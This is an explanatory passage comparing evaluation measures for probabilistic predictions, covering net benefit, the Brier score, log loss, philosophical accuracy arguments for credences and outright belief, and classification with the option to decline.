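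At a single threshold the two approaches can't disagree about which model is better. If a false positive costs t and a false negative 1 − t, as before, then

net benefit = share of class 1 − average cost / (1 − t)

They can still differ when we average over thresholds, because dividing by 1 − t gives high thresholds more weight. This hardly matters between 5% and 20%, where the factor 1/(1 − t) rises only from 1.05 to 1.25, but between 50% and 95% it rises from 2 to 20.

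Flores and colleagues use the example of prostate cancer to defend their own weighting. They suppose that patients agree on how bad an untreated cancer is but differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment. Those who mind them more gain less from treatment, even if the cancer is real. The Brier score's weighting allows for this, while net benefit treats every cancer found as equally valuable. If patients all gained equally from having a cancer found and differed only in how they felt about false alarms, net benefit would be the better scale. Many supporters of decision curves avoid the question by not averaging, and let readers look up their own threshold on the curve.

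### Degrees of belief and outright belief

Philosophers have a similar debate about what it means for a person's beliefs to be accurate. Some start from credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Others start from outright beliefs, where a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement.

Those who start from credences usually score them with a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score. Joyce used such scores in 1998 to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone violates these laws by having a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case, which is lower and therefore more accurate.

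An outright belief is simply true or false. Let a true belief be worth R, a false one −W, and suspending judgement zero. For someone with credence c in a claim, believing it has an expected value of

cR − (1 − c)W

which is positive exactly when c is above W/(R + W). If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 0.8. Dorst (2019), in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, uses this to defend the Lockean thesis, which says that we should believe whatever we are sufficiently confident of. The threshold can change with the context, since R and W can.

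Easwaran (2016) makes a related argument in *Dr. Truthlove*, but explains probabilities in terms of beliefs instead of the reverse. A person might have only outright beliefs, and want them to be true and not false. If those beliefs maximise expected value under some probability function, no other set of beliefs is certain to do better. Probabilities can then be a convenient way to describe a sensible set of beliefs, even if nobody actually has credences.

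The best-known difficulty is the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. A Lockean with a threshold of 99% believes that each ticket will lose and also that one will win, and these beliefs can't all be true. If a true belief gains R = 1 point and a false one loses W = 99, the beliefs about the individual tickets are certain to score 999 − 99 = 900, while suspending judgement on all of them scores 0. A philosopher who cares only about accuracy can accept the inconsistency. Others take it as a sign that rational belief requires more than a high probability.

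*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) connects accuracy with action through Schervish's theorem, which shows that a proper loss is a weighted sum of decision losses over different probability thresholds. If someone will face many decisions with different stakes, a strictly proper score of a credence can be read as the average loss from acting on it. The right score then depends on the decisions the person expects to face. Philosophers who value accuracy for its own sake can accept the theorem without this reading, but they need another reason to prefer the Brier score to log loss.

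### Matching the measure to the decision

For a practical evaluation, the choice depends mostly on what is known about the consequences of each kind of error and on what the user may do with a case. The table extends a similar one by Flores and colleagues.

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Every case needs a label and all mistakes are equally bad | Error rate |
| One kind of mistake is worse, by a known ratio | Average cost, or net benefit, at that threshold |
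| The ratio varies within known limits | Brier score or log loss restricted to those thresholds |
| The costs are unknown or may change | Brier score or log loss |
| Only a fixed number of cases can be selected | Share of class 1 among the selected cases |
| The user may decline to decide, at a known cost | Average cost, including the cost of declining |

A model can be trained with one measure and evaluated with another. A team that only sorts mail into two folders can train several models with log loss and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on new cases, if there are enough cases to tell their error rates apart.

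Things change if the user can decline. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and declining costs d, for example because a specialist then has to look at the case. With two classes and d below 1/2, the cheapest rule is to decline whenever η is between d and 1 − d. Let d be 0.1, and suppose that η is 0.98 for 80% of cases and 0.60 for the rest. A model that predicts η exactly declines on the uncertain cases, at an average cost of

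0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.036

Another model predicts 0.95 for everyone. It gives the same argmax labels and has the same error rate when it must label every case. But it never declines to label a case, so its average loss is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.096.

The hinge loss doesn't help here because its ideal scores don't show which cases are uncertain. Bartlett and Tewari's mixture is enough if the penalty for declining is at least a quarter of the penalty for a mistake, since both thresholds then lie between 1/4 and 3/4. If the penalty for declining is smaller, the thresholds are closer to 0 and 1, so the loss must have ideal scores that show those probabilities too.
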